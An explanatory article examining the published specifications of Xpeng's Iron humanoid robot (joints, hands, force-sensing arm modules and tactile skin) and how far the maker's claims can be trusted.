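# Xpeng's Iron humanoid robot of November 2026: body, sensors and onboard computing

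## What Iron is, and how to read a humanoid robot's specifications

Iron is a humanoid robot from Xpeng, an electric car maker based in Guangzhou, China. Xpeng presented the version it plans to mass-produce on 25 November 2026, at the company's eighth AI Day. The robot stands 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), a trade-press account of the talk by He Xiaopeng, Xpeng's chairman and chief executive. One Iron gave a speech on stage, and Xpeng wants others to greet customers and explain cars in its showrooms from early 2027.

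The presentation centred on three specifications and a claim about method. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its joints can move. More than 1,500 tactile sensing points measure contact on its surface, and Xpeng says they cover over 80% of core areas such as the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet. Three Turing chips, AI processors designed by Xpeng, supply 2,250 TOPS, or trill ­ion operations per second. Xpeng also claims that a robot's brain and body must develop together. In its Chinese press release, which appears in *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026) on the finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), the company argues that models, control software and hardware jointly limit what a machine can do, so progress in only one of them soon stops helping.

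Xpeng calls the design that follows from this claim the Turing architecture. *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) describes three levels of control above the hardware. System 2 interprets goals and plans tasks, System 1 chooses actions based on the surroundings and the state of the body, and System 0 handles control in real time. If a visitor asked to see the boot of a car, System 2 would plan a walk to the rear of the car and an explanation, System 1 would choose the path and gestures, and System 0 would drive the joints and keep the robot upright. Goals and actions pass down through the levels, while the state of the body and the results of each action pass back up.

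### From the first Iron to the production version

Xpeng first showed an Iron in November 2024. EVMagz reported that this version was 178 cm tall and weighed 70 kg. It already ran on the Turing chip, which Xpeng originally designed for cars (DIGITIMES, *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars*, 2026).

In November 2025 the company introduced a redesign with a flexible spine, synthetic muscles and soft skin over the whole body. TechNode (2025) gave its height as under 170 cm. Open's *XPENG’s IRON Comes Alive* recounts that the robot crossed the stage with a catwalk stride so humanlike that He cut open its skin to prove nobody was inside. Open also lists 82 degrees of freedom for this version, 22 of them in each hand.

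Xpeng opened a production line for Iron on 8 September 2026, and one of the robots walked off it after final assembly. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) notes that humanoid makers have mostly built their machines in small batches and partly by hand. Xpeng, by contrast, says it has automated more than 80% of the core processes on its line. In its English release on the opening, XPENG (2026) counted eight generations of prototypes over eight years, some with four legs and some with two.

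Adorno (2026), reporting from the event in *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy*, says the robot of November 2026 is the ninth generation and the fourth with a human shape. The three Irons in the table below are therefore only part of the family. Adorno also reports that the robot's purpose had changed. Xpeng's engineers had earlier described its look as deliberately provocative, but the vice-chairman, Brian Gu, now wanted something plainer that would fit into offices, shops and lobbies. There were also practical reasons for a plainer look, as He Xiaopeng said that clothes on the robot could block its sensors, dull its sense of touch and interfere with cooling.

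| | November 2024 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 178 cm | under 170 cm | 170 cm |
| Weight | 70 kg | 70 kg (weakly sourced) | 62 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 200 (with 60 joints) | 82 (22 per hand) | 76 (21 per hand) |
| Chips | Turing | three Turing, 2,250 TOPS | three Turing, 2,250 TOPS |

The middle column is the least reliable. Its weight of 70 kg comes from the newsletter asiabits and from a robot directory, heymanoid's *IRON*. The directory also lists the 2024 height of 178 cm, so its weight may describe the older machine too. The table therefore does not establish that Iron lost 8 kg in a year. The newsletter also gives a total of 3,000 TOPS, whereas Electrek (2025) reported 2,250 from the same event.

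Much of what Xpeng presented in November 2026 was already public. On 24 August the company announced that its robotics business had raised more than 900 million US dollars. *何小鹏回应机器人业务获融资* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), repeated the official description of Iron, which listed 76 degrees of freedom (21 in each hand), three Turing chips and 2,250 TOPS. The computing total dates from the 2025 version. At the November event, Xpeng added the robot's height, weight and number of tactile points, which appear in neither the August description nor the September release. It also added a count of the movements in the neck, hips and waist, charging figures, and the Turing architecture.

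### When Xpeng plans to build and sell it

Xpeng plans to begin what it calls hardware mass production in January 2027. The first robots will work for Xpeng itself, "interning" as shopping guides in its stores in China in the first quarter. The official launch follows in the second quarter, and Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026) reports that a worldwide rollout is planned for the second half of the year. Adorno noted that Xpeng had not yet sold any of the robots at the time of the November event.

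January is slightly later than Xpeng's original target. In November 2025, TechNode reported that the company was aiming for mass production by late 2026, and Xpeng repeated the end-of-year target when it opened the line in September. Xpeng moved the date to 1 January on an earnings call on 16 November, according to Modern Robotics' *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). A delay of a few weeks matters little by itself, and Xpeng still plans to start sales in 2027. It matters more that the milestone covers the hardware, with abilities to be added later through software updates, so a factory at full speed in January would not show that the robot can do a given job. Xpeng had also not said at the event how many robots it would build.

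Modern Robotics reported in early December that about 98% of planned production is for commercial partners, that the most promising early jobs are as showroom and museum guides, and that the price is above 300,000 yuan. He expects wider use in homes around 2029 or later, and in TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) he names safety and the ability to do practical tasks as the conditions for it. He told the AI Day audience that Iron would not be a perfect employee and that for now it suits steady, repetitive work.

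### What the numbers measure

A door hinge has one degree of freedom, because the door can only swing, and so does an elbow that only bends. A shoulder has three, because the arm can swing forwards, lift out to the side and turn about its own length. Joints and degrees of freedom are therefore different counts, although press reports often mix them up. Modern Robotics describes the new Iron as having "76 joints", and asiabits reported 82 joints for the 2025 version, although TechNode had reported more than 60 for that robot.

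Even a maker's own total can be hard to interpret. Xpeng's release *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, lists 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom for the first Iron. If every joint had three degrees of freedom, as a shoulder does, the total would be only 180. Xpeng must have counted some other way, so the 200 can't be compared with the 82 and 76 given for later versions. The published total fell by more than half in 2025, yet Electrek's reporter, who had seen both robots, found that the newer one walked much more smoothly.

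The distribution of the degrees of freedom also matters. Iron's two hands account for 42 of its 76, leaving 34 for the rest of the body. A robot with simple grippers could have the same total and a far more flexible trunk. Some degrees of freedom have no motor. He attributed the 2025 robot's gentle stride partly to toes that bend passively under load. The total also does not show how strong, fast or precise any of the movements is.

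A tactile sensing point is a place on the robot's surface where it measures contact. The location of these points matters as well as their number. People can read Braille with a fingertip but not an elbow because the fingertip has far more nerve endings in the same area. Similarly, a few hundred points on a robot's fingers would be more useful for holding a paper cup than a thousand on its back. The kind of measurement also matters, since a sensor that registers only touch or no touch cannot detect that the cup is starting to slide. Xpeng says that Iron's points give feedback on contact, friction and slip. He nevertheless named touch as the main technical problem still to solve, according to Modern Robotics.

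TOPS (trillions of operations per second) measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, counting each multiplication or addition as one operation. It is a poor guide to how quickly a chip completes a real task, because chips stand idle when memory cannot deliver numbers fast enough, and a manufacturer can reach a higher total by counting operations on shorter, less precise numbers. Xpeng's September release gives "up to" 2,250 TOPS, while Gasgoo's report of the November talk gives 2,250 TOPS of "effective" computing power. The total is the same as in 2025, so it cannot explain any improvement in the robot since then.

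A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. An ordinary chatbot given a photograph of a table can answer that the cup is to the left of the plate, while a VLA given a live picture and the words "hand me the cup" outputs commands that move the arm. The version number is the easiest figure to misread here, because it is part of a product name and a higher one does not necessarily reflect a measured gain. In its Chinese release, Xpeng describes the Turing architecture as an extension of its second-generation VLA, which already runs in its cars, but in the German release, XPENG (2026), it labels the whole architecture "VLA 3.0".

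Much the same applies to the data behind the model. Xpeng collects data and tests its training in more than 250 scenarios across 15 types of job, figures that describe what went into the model. The list of first jobs is shorter. As of September, Xpeng planned to use Iron in its stores and on its own industrial sites to receive and guide visitors, present cars, carry out inspections, accompany patrols and handle small items, according to its release and Xinhua. He says the abilities of the robot's hands are still at an early stage.

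### Four kinds of evidence

Almost everything in the preceding paragraphs is a published specification, a figure that the maker states about its own product. Some specifications, such as the height of 170 cm and the weight of 62 kg, are easy to trust because any customer could check them with a tape measure and scales. Others depend on conditions that the maker has to spell out. For example, Xpeng's figure of 1.5 hours of operation from a 20-minute charge depends on whether the robot is standing and talking or carrying boxes up a staircase. Dozens of outlets print the same number, but most of them took it from one presentation and one press release, so their agreement confirms only that Xpeng announced it, not that it is accurate.

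A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once, at a time and place its maker chose. The audience does not see the failed rehearsals and cannot easily tell how much of the performance was scripted, or whether a person was steering the robot from a distance (teleoperation). Xpeng said that nobody controlled Iron remotely at the November event, but Modern Robotics pointed out that outsiders could not check this. The cut made in the robot's skin a year earlier showed that no person was inside, but not whether someone was controlling it remotely.

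Makers also run their own tests, which can be far more informative than a show because they repeat a task under known conditions. Xpeng reports more than 600 automated quality checks on its assembly line and more than 1,000 tests on whole robots, but it published those counts without pass marks or failure rates, and they don't show how hard the tests were. A maker's test is most convincing when the result is unwelcome. According to a press report copied into a forum thread, *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*, the company spent a year trying Iron at tightening screws on its own assembly line and concluded that the robot did worse than its employees and cost too much to repair. A copy in a forum thread is a weak source, but Xpeng had no obvious reason to invent the result.

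In an independent test, people with no stake in the sales choose the tasks, run them on a robot that the maker has not specially prepared, and publish the failures with the successes. Modern Robotics had seen no such test of Iron when it last revised its report on 5 December 2026. In the store trials of early 2027, customers will ask the robot unrehearsed questions, but Xpeng owns the robots and will decide which results to release.

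## Published specifications: skeleton, joints and hands

### Skeleton, padding and skin

Iron has a rigid skeleton, a soft layer around it and a skin on the outside. The skeleton combines high-strength steel with a magnesium-aluminium alloy, according to 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), a Chinese press account of He Xiaopeng's talk. Xpeng says these materials make the frame stronger and help the robot run longer on a charge. The longer running time would come from lower weight, since a motor uses less energy to swing a lighter leg. A steel part weighs about three to four times as much as a light-alloy part of the same shape. Xpeng has not said which parts of the skeleton are steel.

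Xpeng covers the robot's whole body with soft padding that it calls "flexible muscle". The padding's elasticity varies by region, so the buttocks feel softer than parts that need firm support. The name is misleading, because a human muscle moves a limb by contracting and Xpeng has described nothing in this layer that contracts. The joints are driven by actuators, which are motor units. XPENG's *More than $900 million raised*, the English release on the August funding round, describes the layer as a flexible lattice. When Xpeng cut open the 2025 robot's leg on stage, the skin lay over this lattice and over separate actuators, according to eWeek's *XPENG Cuts Open IRON Robot on Stage*.

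The padding also gives the robot its figure. In February 2026, XPENG (2026) published measurements for a male and a female form of the 2025 robot, both built on one skeleton. Both were 173 cm tall, with a shoulder width of 47 cm and a leg length of 88 cm, but the male waist measured 72.5 cm and the female waist 63 cm. If the waists were round, 1.5 cm of extra padding all round would account for the difference. According to CleanTechnica (2026), the soft mesh also limits damage if the robot bumps into an obstacle and makes it feel more human to the touch.

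The skin covers the joints as well as the limbs, for what Xpeng says are reasons of appearance and safety. A bare mechanical elbow closes like a pair of scissors, and continuous skin keeps a child's fingers out of the gap. But the skin over a knee must stretch and fold at every step, so the motor has to work against it and the material wears. Xpeng has not said how many bends the skin can withstand.

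The February release also gives the 2025 robot's weight as 65 kg, which is better evidence than the heymanoid directory's 70 kg. It suggests that Iron has since become about 3 kg lighter, not the 8 kg that the directory's figure would imply. The height is less certain, since 173 cm contradicts TechNode's "under 170 cm" for the same robot.

### Where the 76 degrees of freedom are

He Xiaopeng said in his talk that the neck has 3 degrees of freedom, the waist and hips have 9 between them, and each hand has 21. These add up to 54, which leaves 22 for the arms, knees, ankles and feet. Xpeng has not published how those 22 are divided, so the arm and leg figures in the table are a reconstruction.

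| Part of the body | Degrees of freedom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 3 | Xpeng |
| Waist and hips | 9 | Xpeng |
| Hands | 42 (21 each) | Xpeng |
| Arms, from shoulder to wrist | 14 (7 each) | reconstruction |
| Legs, from knee to toes | 8 (4 each) | reconstruction |
| Whole body | 76 | Xpeng |

A human arm has seven degrees of freedom by the usual count: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one for turning the forearm and two at the wrist. Six would be enough to put the hand in any position within reach and at any angle. The seventh lets the elbow move while the hand stays still, as when a person keeps a palm flat on a table and swings the elbow outwards. A robot needs this freedom to reach around a car door without hitting it.

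In the reconstruction, each leg would have one degree of freedom at the knee, two at the ankle and one at the toes. Assuming three at each hip, the hips would account for six of the nine degrees of freedom for the waist and hips. The other three would be in the waist, for leaning forwards, leaning sideways and twisting.

Another division also adds up to 22. If each shoulder blade could move separately, each side would have eight degrees of freedom from shoulder to wrist, and each leg would need only three below the hip. XPENG's February release listed both a human-like shoulder blade and a human-like forefoot among the 2025 robot's features, so the total alone is not enough to determine which division is correct.

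He Xiaopeng said 76 was more than twice the industry average. That comparison depends heavily on whether the robots in the average have hands or simple grippers.

### Why the total fell from 82

The new robot has 76 degrees of freedom, down from 82 in the 2025 robot. Each hand lost one, and the rest of the body went from 38 to 34. XPENG was still publishing the figure of 82 in February 2026, and the August funding announcement gave 76.

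Xpeng has not explained the reduction, but cost is a plausible reason. Every driven joint needs a motor, gears, a sensor and wiring, which have to be installed and later repaired. Repair costs were already a drawback for Iron in the screw-tightening trial described in *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*.

Weight is a weaker explanation. Shrinking the 2025 robot from 173 to 170 cm in the same proportions would have reduced its volume by about 5%, and its weight from 65 kg to about 61.7 kg. The new robot weighs 62 kg, so the difference in size could account for the whole loss even if Xpeng had removed no joints, although it may also have saved weight in some places and added it in others.

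Fewer joints also mean fewer parts that can fail, but removing six helps only a little unless they were unusually fragile. Suppose each degree of freedom had its own motor and a 1% chance of failing in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. A robot with 82 degrees of freedom would have a 56% chance of at least one failure that year, compared with 53% for a robot with 76. Making the remaining joints more reliable would help far more.

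Xpeng may also have removed less than the totals suggest. If it included the 2025 robot's passive toe joints in the 82 but left such joints out of the 76, part of the drop would come from a change in counting. The company has changed its counting method before, as the total of 200 for the first Iron shows.

### How the hands work

Each hand is about the size of an adult man's. He Xiaopeng's reason for copying the human hand so closely is that people designed their tools for it, according to 快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026). A robot with a hand of the same size and shape could use an ordinary screwdriver or remote control, so its owner would not have to buy special equipment.

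The count of 21 degrees of freedom matches a common model of the human hand, which assigns four to each finger and five to the thumb. A finger can bend at three knuckles and move sideways at the base. Xpeng has not said whether it divides the 21 this way.

Xpeng used a very small harmonic joint to make its 2025 hand human-sized, according to CGTN (2025), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster. In a harmonic drive, an oval core presses a thin, flexible toothed ring against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the flexible ring has 100 teeth and the rigid one 102, the output turns once for every 50 turns of the motor. This lets a small, fast motor produce slow, strong movement through a gearbox thin enough for a hand. Xpeng has not said whether the 2026 hand uses the same design.

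Xpeng has not said how many motors the hand contains, so it is unclear how many of the 21 degrees of freedom can be controlled independently. Many robot hands have coupled joints, in which a cable or linkage makes one joint bend whenever its neighbour does. Human fingers behave similarly, since most people can't bend the last joint without bending the middle one. Coupling requires fewer motors and works well for gripping a bottle, but it gives less control over a small object that the fingers have to turn or slide.

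凤凰网 describes the hand as having 21 finger joints, but a joint that always follows its neighbour adds no degree of freedom. If 21 is the number of joints, and the last joint of each of the four fingers follows the one before it, the hand has only 17 degrees of freedom and the whole body would have 68. By contrast, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT specifies 20 "active" degrees of freedom for its OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, meaning that motors drive all 20. A motor count from Xpeng would settle how many degrees of freedom Iron's hand has.

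Xpeng says that the hand can perform 33 classes of operation in five groups: grasping, fine assembly, moving an object within the hand, flexible interaction and using tools. The individual actions include pinching, rubbing, twisting, inserting and fastening. This list is more useful than a joint count because it describes what the hand can do, but Xpeng has not published a success rate for any of the classes, so the list does not show how reliably the hand performs them.

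Tool use is one of the five groups, but He Xiaopeng told the audience that Iron cannot yet use very many tools. His argument for the human shape therefore describes what the hand should eventually make possible. The joints may already be good enough, with the sensing and software still behind, but the published specifications are not enough to determine which of these limits tool use.

Xpeng also keeps the surface of the palm between 25 and 40°C, a range that includes the normal skin temperature of a human hand. Several heat sources spread warmth evenly, two ducts carry air through the hand, and a control loop measures and adjusts the surface temperature. The ducts probably help with cooling too, since the motors produce heat inside a small, padded hand. He Xiaopeng explained the feature by saying that most people would hesitate to hold a robot's hand, and that Iron's should feel neither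 cold in winter nor hot in summer. Iron is due to greet customers in showrooms, so the temperature of its hands may matter sooner than their ability to turn a screwdriver.

### Arm joints that measure force

For the arms, Xpeng developed a force-controlled joint module that combines a motor, gearing and force sensing in one unit. According to 智东西, the module is smaller than a can of cola and can sense torques (turning forces) below 0.03 newton-metres (Nm). A push of one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, produces a torque of 1 Nm when it acts one metre from a joint.

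A force-controlled joint detects resistance, so the arm can stop or give way if it meets something unexpected, such as a customer's shoulder. A joint that controls only its position would keep pushing harder, up to its limit, until it reached the angle set by the software. Force control also helps with tasks such as wiping a table, where the hand has to press steadily on a surface whose exact height is unknown.

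The figure of 0.03 Nm is easier to judge as a force at the fingertip, which is the torque divided by the fingertip's distance from the joint. The table is based on the assumptions that a robot 170 cm tall has arms of human proportions and that the force acts at right angles to an outstretched arm.

| Joint | Distance to fingertip | Force at fingertip | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 0.75 m | 0.04 N | 4 g |
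| Elbow | 0.43 m | 0.07 N | 7 g |
| Wrist | 0.18 m | 0.17 N | 17 g |

A sheet of A4 office paper weighs about 5 g. If the claim holds for a module at the shoulder, Iron could in principle detect such a sheet laid across its fingertips without sensors in the hand. The shoulder is the most sensitive of the three joints in this calculation because the arm acts as a long lever.

In practice, the shoulder also has to carry the arm. A human arm makes up about 5% of body weight, which for Iron would be roughly 3 kg. When the robot holds such an arm straight out, with its centre of mass 0.3 m from the shoulder, gravity produces a torque of about 9 Nm, 300 times the smallest torque that the module is supposed to sense. To detect the sheet of paper, the software would have to calculate the torque from the arm's weight to within about a third of one per cent and subtract it, and do the same for the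 forces from the arm speeding up or slowing down. Stretching of the skin and padding over the joint would add further error.

It is also unclear whether the published figure is the smallest change the module can register or the largest error in its readings. A torque sensor can register small changes and still be inaccurate, just as a bathroom scale that displays steps of 0.1 kg can be wrong by 2 kg. Xpeng has not described the test, so the module may have been alone on a bench or inside a moving arm.

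There is a further question about how the module senses torque at all. The most direct method is to put a sensor on the output side of the gears, where the joint meets the limb. In July 2026 Xpeng applied for a patent on a method that does without one, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) reported in *小鹏汽车申请关节模组输出力矩检测方法及机器人专利*. When the joint receives a command for a certain torque, the controller reads how fast the joint is turning under its present load. It then looks up a coefficient that matches that speed and command, and uses it with the current flowing into the motor to calculate the actual output. In simplified form:

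output torque = coefficient (speed, commanded torque) × motor current

For example, if the coefficient were 5 Nm per ampere and the motor drew 2 amperes, the joint would deliver 10 Nm. A single fixed coefficient would not be accurate enough, because friction in the gears takes a different share of the motor's torque at different speeds and loads. Xpeng says in the application that the method saves the space a sensor would occupy and avoids a signal delay at the end of the drive train, so the joint responds faster.

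The space saved would suit a module smaller than a cola can, but the report on the patent does not connect the method with Iron. If the robot does use it, the 0.03 Nm figure would be more surprising. A very light touch on the hand may be too weak to overcome the friction in the gears, and the motor current would then change too little for the controller to measure. A sensor on the output side of the gears does not have this problem.

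### Why a walking robot needs a waist

He Xiaopeng said that many robots take tiny steps or seem to slide along partly because they have no waist. Xpeng gave Iron nine degrees of freedom in the waist and hips to address this. According to 快科技, Xpeng's engineers summed up the idea in a rhyme, which says roughly that a step should send the hip forward and a turn should begin with a twist of the waist.

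When a person steps forward with the right leg, the right side of the pelvis moves forward too. The chest turns slightly the other way and the left arm swings ahead, which cancels most of the twist and keeps the head and shoulders facing forwards. A robot needs a joint between the pelvis and chest to do this. Without one, any turn of the pelvis swings the whole upper body from side to side. The designer can avoid this by keeping the pelvis from turning and moving only the legs, but the walk then looks stiff.

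The gain in step length is modest. If the hip joints are 18 cm apart, turning the pelvis by 10° puts one hip about 3 cm ahead of the other. A waist matters more for balance and appearance, because it lets the upper body counter the movement of the legs. It also helps with other movements Xpeng mentions, such as turning round and sitting down. To sit, a person pushes the hips back and leans the trunk forward to keep their weight above their feet until the chair supports it, and a robot that cannot lean far enough will drop onto the seat.

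The 2025 robot had passive toes that bent under its weight, without a motor. They let the heel rise at the end of each step while the toes stayed on the ground, as in a human foot. A rigid foot has to tip over its front edge or leave the floor all at once. Xpeng has not said whether the production version keeps the passive toes.

A body that can move like a person's is also easier to train on recordings of people. If the recordings show the pelvis turning at each step, a robot with a waist can copy the turn directly, but a robot without one has to substitute another movement. Xpeng says it trained Iron's walk on several hundred million frames of human movement and that the robot adjusts its gait by itself. At 30 frames per second, every hundred million frames would be about 926 hours of recording.

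Iron's smooth walk comes partly from its purpose-made shoes, whose rippled rubber soles Xpeng says can grip carpet, tiles and fairly smooth floors. The company says the footsteps are below 55 decibels, and 智东西 reports about 52 for the walk on stage. Either level would be quieter than normal conversation, but Xpeng did not say how far away the microphone was. In the open, doubling the distance lowers a reading by about 6 decibels, so footsteps that measured 52 decibels from two metres away would measure about 58 from one.

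## Published specifications: touch, vision and hearing

Torque-sensing joints, like those in Iron's arms, can detect that something is pressing on the hand, but not which finger is touching the object or whether it has started to slide. Detecting that requires sensors in the skin, where Xpeng says Iron has more than 1,500 sensing points.

### What touch does during a grasp

Xpeng says Iron can already pick up a crisp and take out an egg, according to 快科技. Cameras mainly guide the hand until it reaches the egg, but the closing fingers then hide the spots they are about to touch. 雷峰网's *对话超维传感李炎辉* (2026), an interview with the touch-sensor company 超维传感, calls this stretch, where vision fails, the "last centimetre".

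At first contact, a few points on the fingertips register light pressure and the controller slows the fingers. The location of those points also matters, because the egg will roll out of the grip if the thumb and finger don't press directly opposite each other. In that case, the hand has to shift before it squeezes.

Friction then has to carry the egg's weight. For a grip between thumb and one finger, the smallest force that works is:

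force from each finger = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

A 60 g egg weighs about 0.6 newtons (N). With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two fingers has to press with 0.6 N to hold it, or 1.2 N if condensation on the shell halves the friction. The shell breaks at roughly 30 N between broad, flat surfaces and at much less under a hard, narrow fingertip. That leaves more room for error than people might expect. A crisp needs hardly any grip but snaps under a few newtons.

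A camera can't measure how slippery the eggshell is, so the robot has to gauge its grip while lifting. As the egg leaves the carton, its weight drags the skin of the fingertips downwards. When this sideways force approaches the limit of friction, the rim of the contact patch starts to slide while the middle still sticks. Sensors that measure sideways force or fast vibration can detect this partial slip, and the controller tightens the grip until it stops. People do the same without thinking. Johansson and Westling found in 1984 that people lifting objects between finger and thumb tighten their grip 60 to 80 milliseconds after a slip begins. An egg in free fall would drop about 2.4 cm in 70 milliseconds, so a robot that reacted much more slowly would have to catch the falling egg.

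The case of Ian Waterman, retold on 凤凰网, illustrates what can happen without such feedback. In 1971, when he was 19, a viral infection left him without most fine touch or any sense of limb position below the neck, though his motor nerves still worked. He had to relearn how to lift a cup by staring at his hand, and his control worsened whenever he looked away. The parallel with robots is loose, because a robot without touch still has sensors that measure its joint angles, but it is closest for grip force. The same article describes underwater robots that retrieve objects such as dropped goggles from the core of a nuclear reactor. Their cameras find the goggles easily, but the robots drop them if the grip is too weak and crush the lenses if it is too strong.

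Most factory robots manage without touch because engineers fix the part, its position and the force in advance. Self-driving cars also manage without it. Ma Daolin, the founder of the robotics company 千觉机器人, pointed out in the same article that they sense their surroundings mainly to avoid contact, while a robot has to make contact to do any work. Xpeng built its first cameras and driving software for the road, so it can reuse much of what it knows about vision, but building cars has given it little practice at handling objects.

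### Where the 1,500 points are

Each hand has 375 tactile sensors, according to 快科技. If each sensor counts as one point, the two hands have 750 points, about half of Iron's total of 1,500. Each sensor can't count as two points, because that would leave none for the rest of the body.

The other 750 or so points have to serve the arms, hips, legs and feet, the remaining areas for which Xpeng claims more than 80% coverage. A person of Iron's height and weight has about 1.7 square metres of skin, of which those areas make up roughly 0.95 square metres. Spreading 750 points over 80% of those areas would give each point about 10 square centimetres, with neighbouring points about 3 cm apart.

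That is enough to detect that a customer has gripped the robot's forearm, and roughly where. The real spacing must vary, and the soles of the feet would benefit from more points than the thighs because differences in pressure across the soles show which way the body is tipping. Xpeng has not published a map of the sensing points. Its list of core areas also leaves out the head, chest and back, so the 80% figure does not apply to the whole body.

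Either each of the 750 points is a pad that responds to pressure anywhere on several square centimetres, or Xpeng counts skin as "covered" when there is a sensor nearby. If each point responded only to a spot a millimetre wide, all 750 together would cover less than a thousandth of the claimed area.

### Can the resolution be 1 mm?

Xpeng also gives a spatial resolution "down to" 1 mm, which 智东西 reports as a figure for "one-dimensional/three-dimensional" sensing. The palm side of a man-sized hand like Iron's, including the fingers, has an area of about 150 square centimetres, so a grid with a point every millimetre would need about 15,000 points. Iron has 375, one fortieth of that, and some may be on the back of the hand.

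| Where the 375 sensors are | Area | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the palm side of the hand | 150 cm² | 6.3 mm |
| Only on the pads of the five fingertips | 15 cm² | 2 mm |
| Packed 1 mm apart | 3.75 cm² | 1 mm |

Even if every sensor were on the fingertips, the average spacing would be 2 mm. At 1 mm, all 375 sensors would fit into a square less than 2 cm across, so the claim cannot describe the whole hand. It could be true of small, dense patches. For instance, placing 50 sensors at the centre of each fingertip would use 250 and leave 125 for the rest of the hand.

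It could also describe interpolation, which means calculating where a contact falls between sensors. A soft skin spreads pressure, so one touch presses on several sensors, and the software can average their positions, weighted by their readings. If two sensors are 6 mm apart and the first reads twice as much pressure as the second, the contact is 2 mm from the first. With clean signals, this method can place a single touch to within 1 mm even though the sensors are much further apart.

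Interpolation can't easily separate two touches that are close together. Two pinheads 3 mm apart would give much the same sensor readings as one blunt object between them. This hardly matters for holding a cup, but it does for finding the slot in a screw head or feeling that two sheets of paper have stuck together. Xpeng has not said which meaning it intends, and the difference affects how useful the hand would be for fine assembly.

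The other half of the phrase probably refers to force. A one-dimensional sensor measures only how hard something presses into the skin, while a three-dimensional one also measures force in the two sideways directions, which the hand needs to judge friction and detect slip. If that reading is right, the share of three-dimensional sensors would be more useful to a buyer than the 1 mm figure. Xpeng has published neither that share nor the smallest force that any of the points can detect. Other makers do advertise sensitivity. 凤凰网 reports that at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a robot hand held a feather while spectators blew on its fingertips, and the sensors registered changes of a few thousandths of a newton.

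### Compared with a human hand

Johansson and Vallbo estimated in *Tactile sensibility in the human hand* (1979) that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch units, each made up of a nerve fibre and the receptors that feed it. They recorded signals from single nerve fibres in volunteers' arms to work out how densely the units lie in different parts of the hand. Iron has one sensor for every 45 of these units.

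The gap between Iron's hand and a human hand is widest at the fingertips. Johansson and Vallbo estimated that human fingertips have about 240 tactile units per square centimetre, compared with fewer than 60 in the palm. Iron averages 2.5 sensors per square centimetre over the palm side of the hand, and moving all 375 sensors to the fingertips would raise the density there to only 25.

The two counts measure slightly different things. Human touch units come in four types, some of which respond to steady pressure and others only to changes such as vibration, whereas one electronic sensor can measure both if the electronics read it often enough. A three-dimensional sensor also supplies three values at each point. The difference in information between Iron's hand and a human hand may therefore be less than 45-fold, but no plausible adjustment of this kind eliminates it. A robot may not need to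 match human touch, because many useful tasks, such as handing over a bottle of water, require far less.

### How tactile sensors work

Resistive sensors contain a rubber or film that conducts electricity better under pressure. They are thin and cheap enough to install by the hundreds, but their readings drift with temperature and wear. The material also takes a moment to recover after the pressure ends, so a controller can register an object that is no longer there.

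In a capacitive sensor, a soft layer separates two small electrodes. Pressure brings them closer and raises the capacitance, the amount of charge they store at a given voltage. Reducing the gap by 10% raises the capacitance by about 11%, so these sensors respond well to a light touch. They can also pick up electrical interference, and the many motors in a robot's hand produce a lot of it.

Magnetic sensors measure how a small magnet moves in a soft skin above a chip. The chip reads the magnetic field in three directions, so one sensor can distinguish pressing from dragging, which makes it suitable for detecting slip. The drawback is that a steel screwdriver or a nearby motor also changes the field.

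Camera-based touch sensors give the finest detail. A tiny camera inside the fingertip films the back of a soft gel as objects dent it, so every pixel carries information about the contact. But the camera needs space behind the gel, and processing its images takes more computing than processing a list of pressures. At 30 frames a second, the images are also 33 milliseconds apart, a large part of the time a person takes to respond to a slip.

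Xpeng has not said which kind of touch sensor Iron uses. The count of 375 fits separate resistive, capacitive or magnetic elements better than cameras, since five fingertip cameras would count as either five sensors or hundreds of thousands of pixels. Three-dimensional sensing would suggest magnetic or capacitive elements. Iron could just as plausibly use a mixture, with good sensors in the fingers and simple pressure pads on the legs.

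The surface temperature of Iron's heated palm can vary by 15 degrees. In any of these designs, that may change a sensor's reading when nothing is touching it, so the software would have to correct for it. He Xiaopeng counts temperature as part of the hand's sense of touch, but Xpeng has not said whether Iron can feel that an object is hot.

### How much touch helps a robot

Yu and colleagues measured the benefit of force feedback in *ForceVLA* (2025), using five tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as inserting a plug. They gave the model that controlled the robot live force and torque readings as well as camera images. Its average success rate was 23.2 percentage points higher than that of π0, the existing vision-language-action model on which they built it, and its success rate reached 80% in the best case. They also changed the network to use the new signal, so the improvement may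 not be due to the sensor alone.

This is good evidence that a robot should sense force, but weaker evidence that it should be covered with sensors. *ForceVLA* used readings of the total force on the end of the arm, which don't show where contact occurred. Iron's force-controlled arm joints might supply something similar. The skin sensors would have to justify their cost on tasks where the location of contact matters, such as turning a small object between the fingers.

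A model trained on camera images can use pictures from almost any camera, but touch sensors from different makers produce images, grids of pressures or lists of forces, and a model trained on one sensor often can't interpret data from another. FTP-1, a model from Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, the robotics company Sharpa and five other institutions, is an attempt to solve this problem. According to 虎嗅网 in *新一轮触觉热，真正值得关注的不只是硬件* (2026), the model divides the hand into 24 functional areas. It sorts each sensor's signals by area, converts them into a common format and passes them to a shared network with 300 million parameters.

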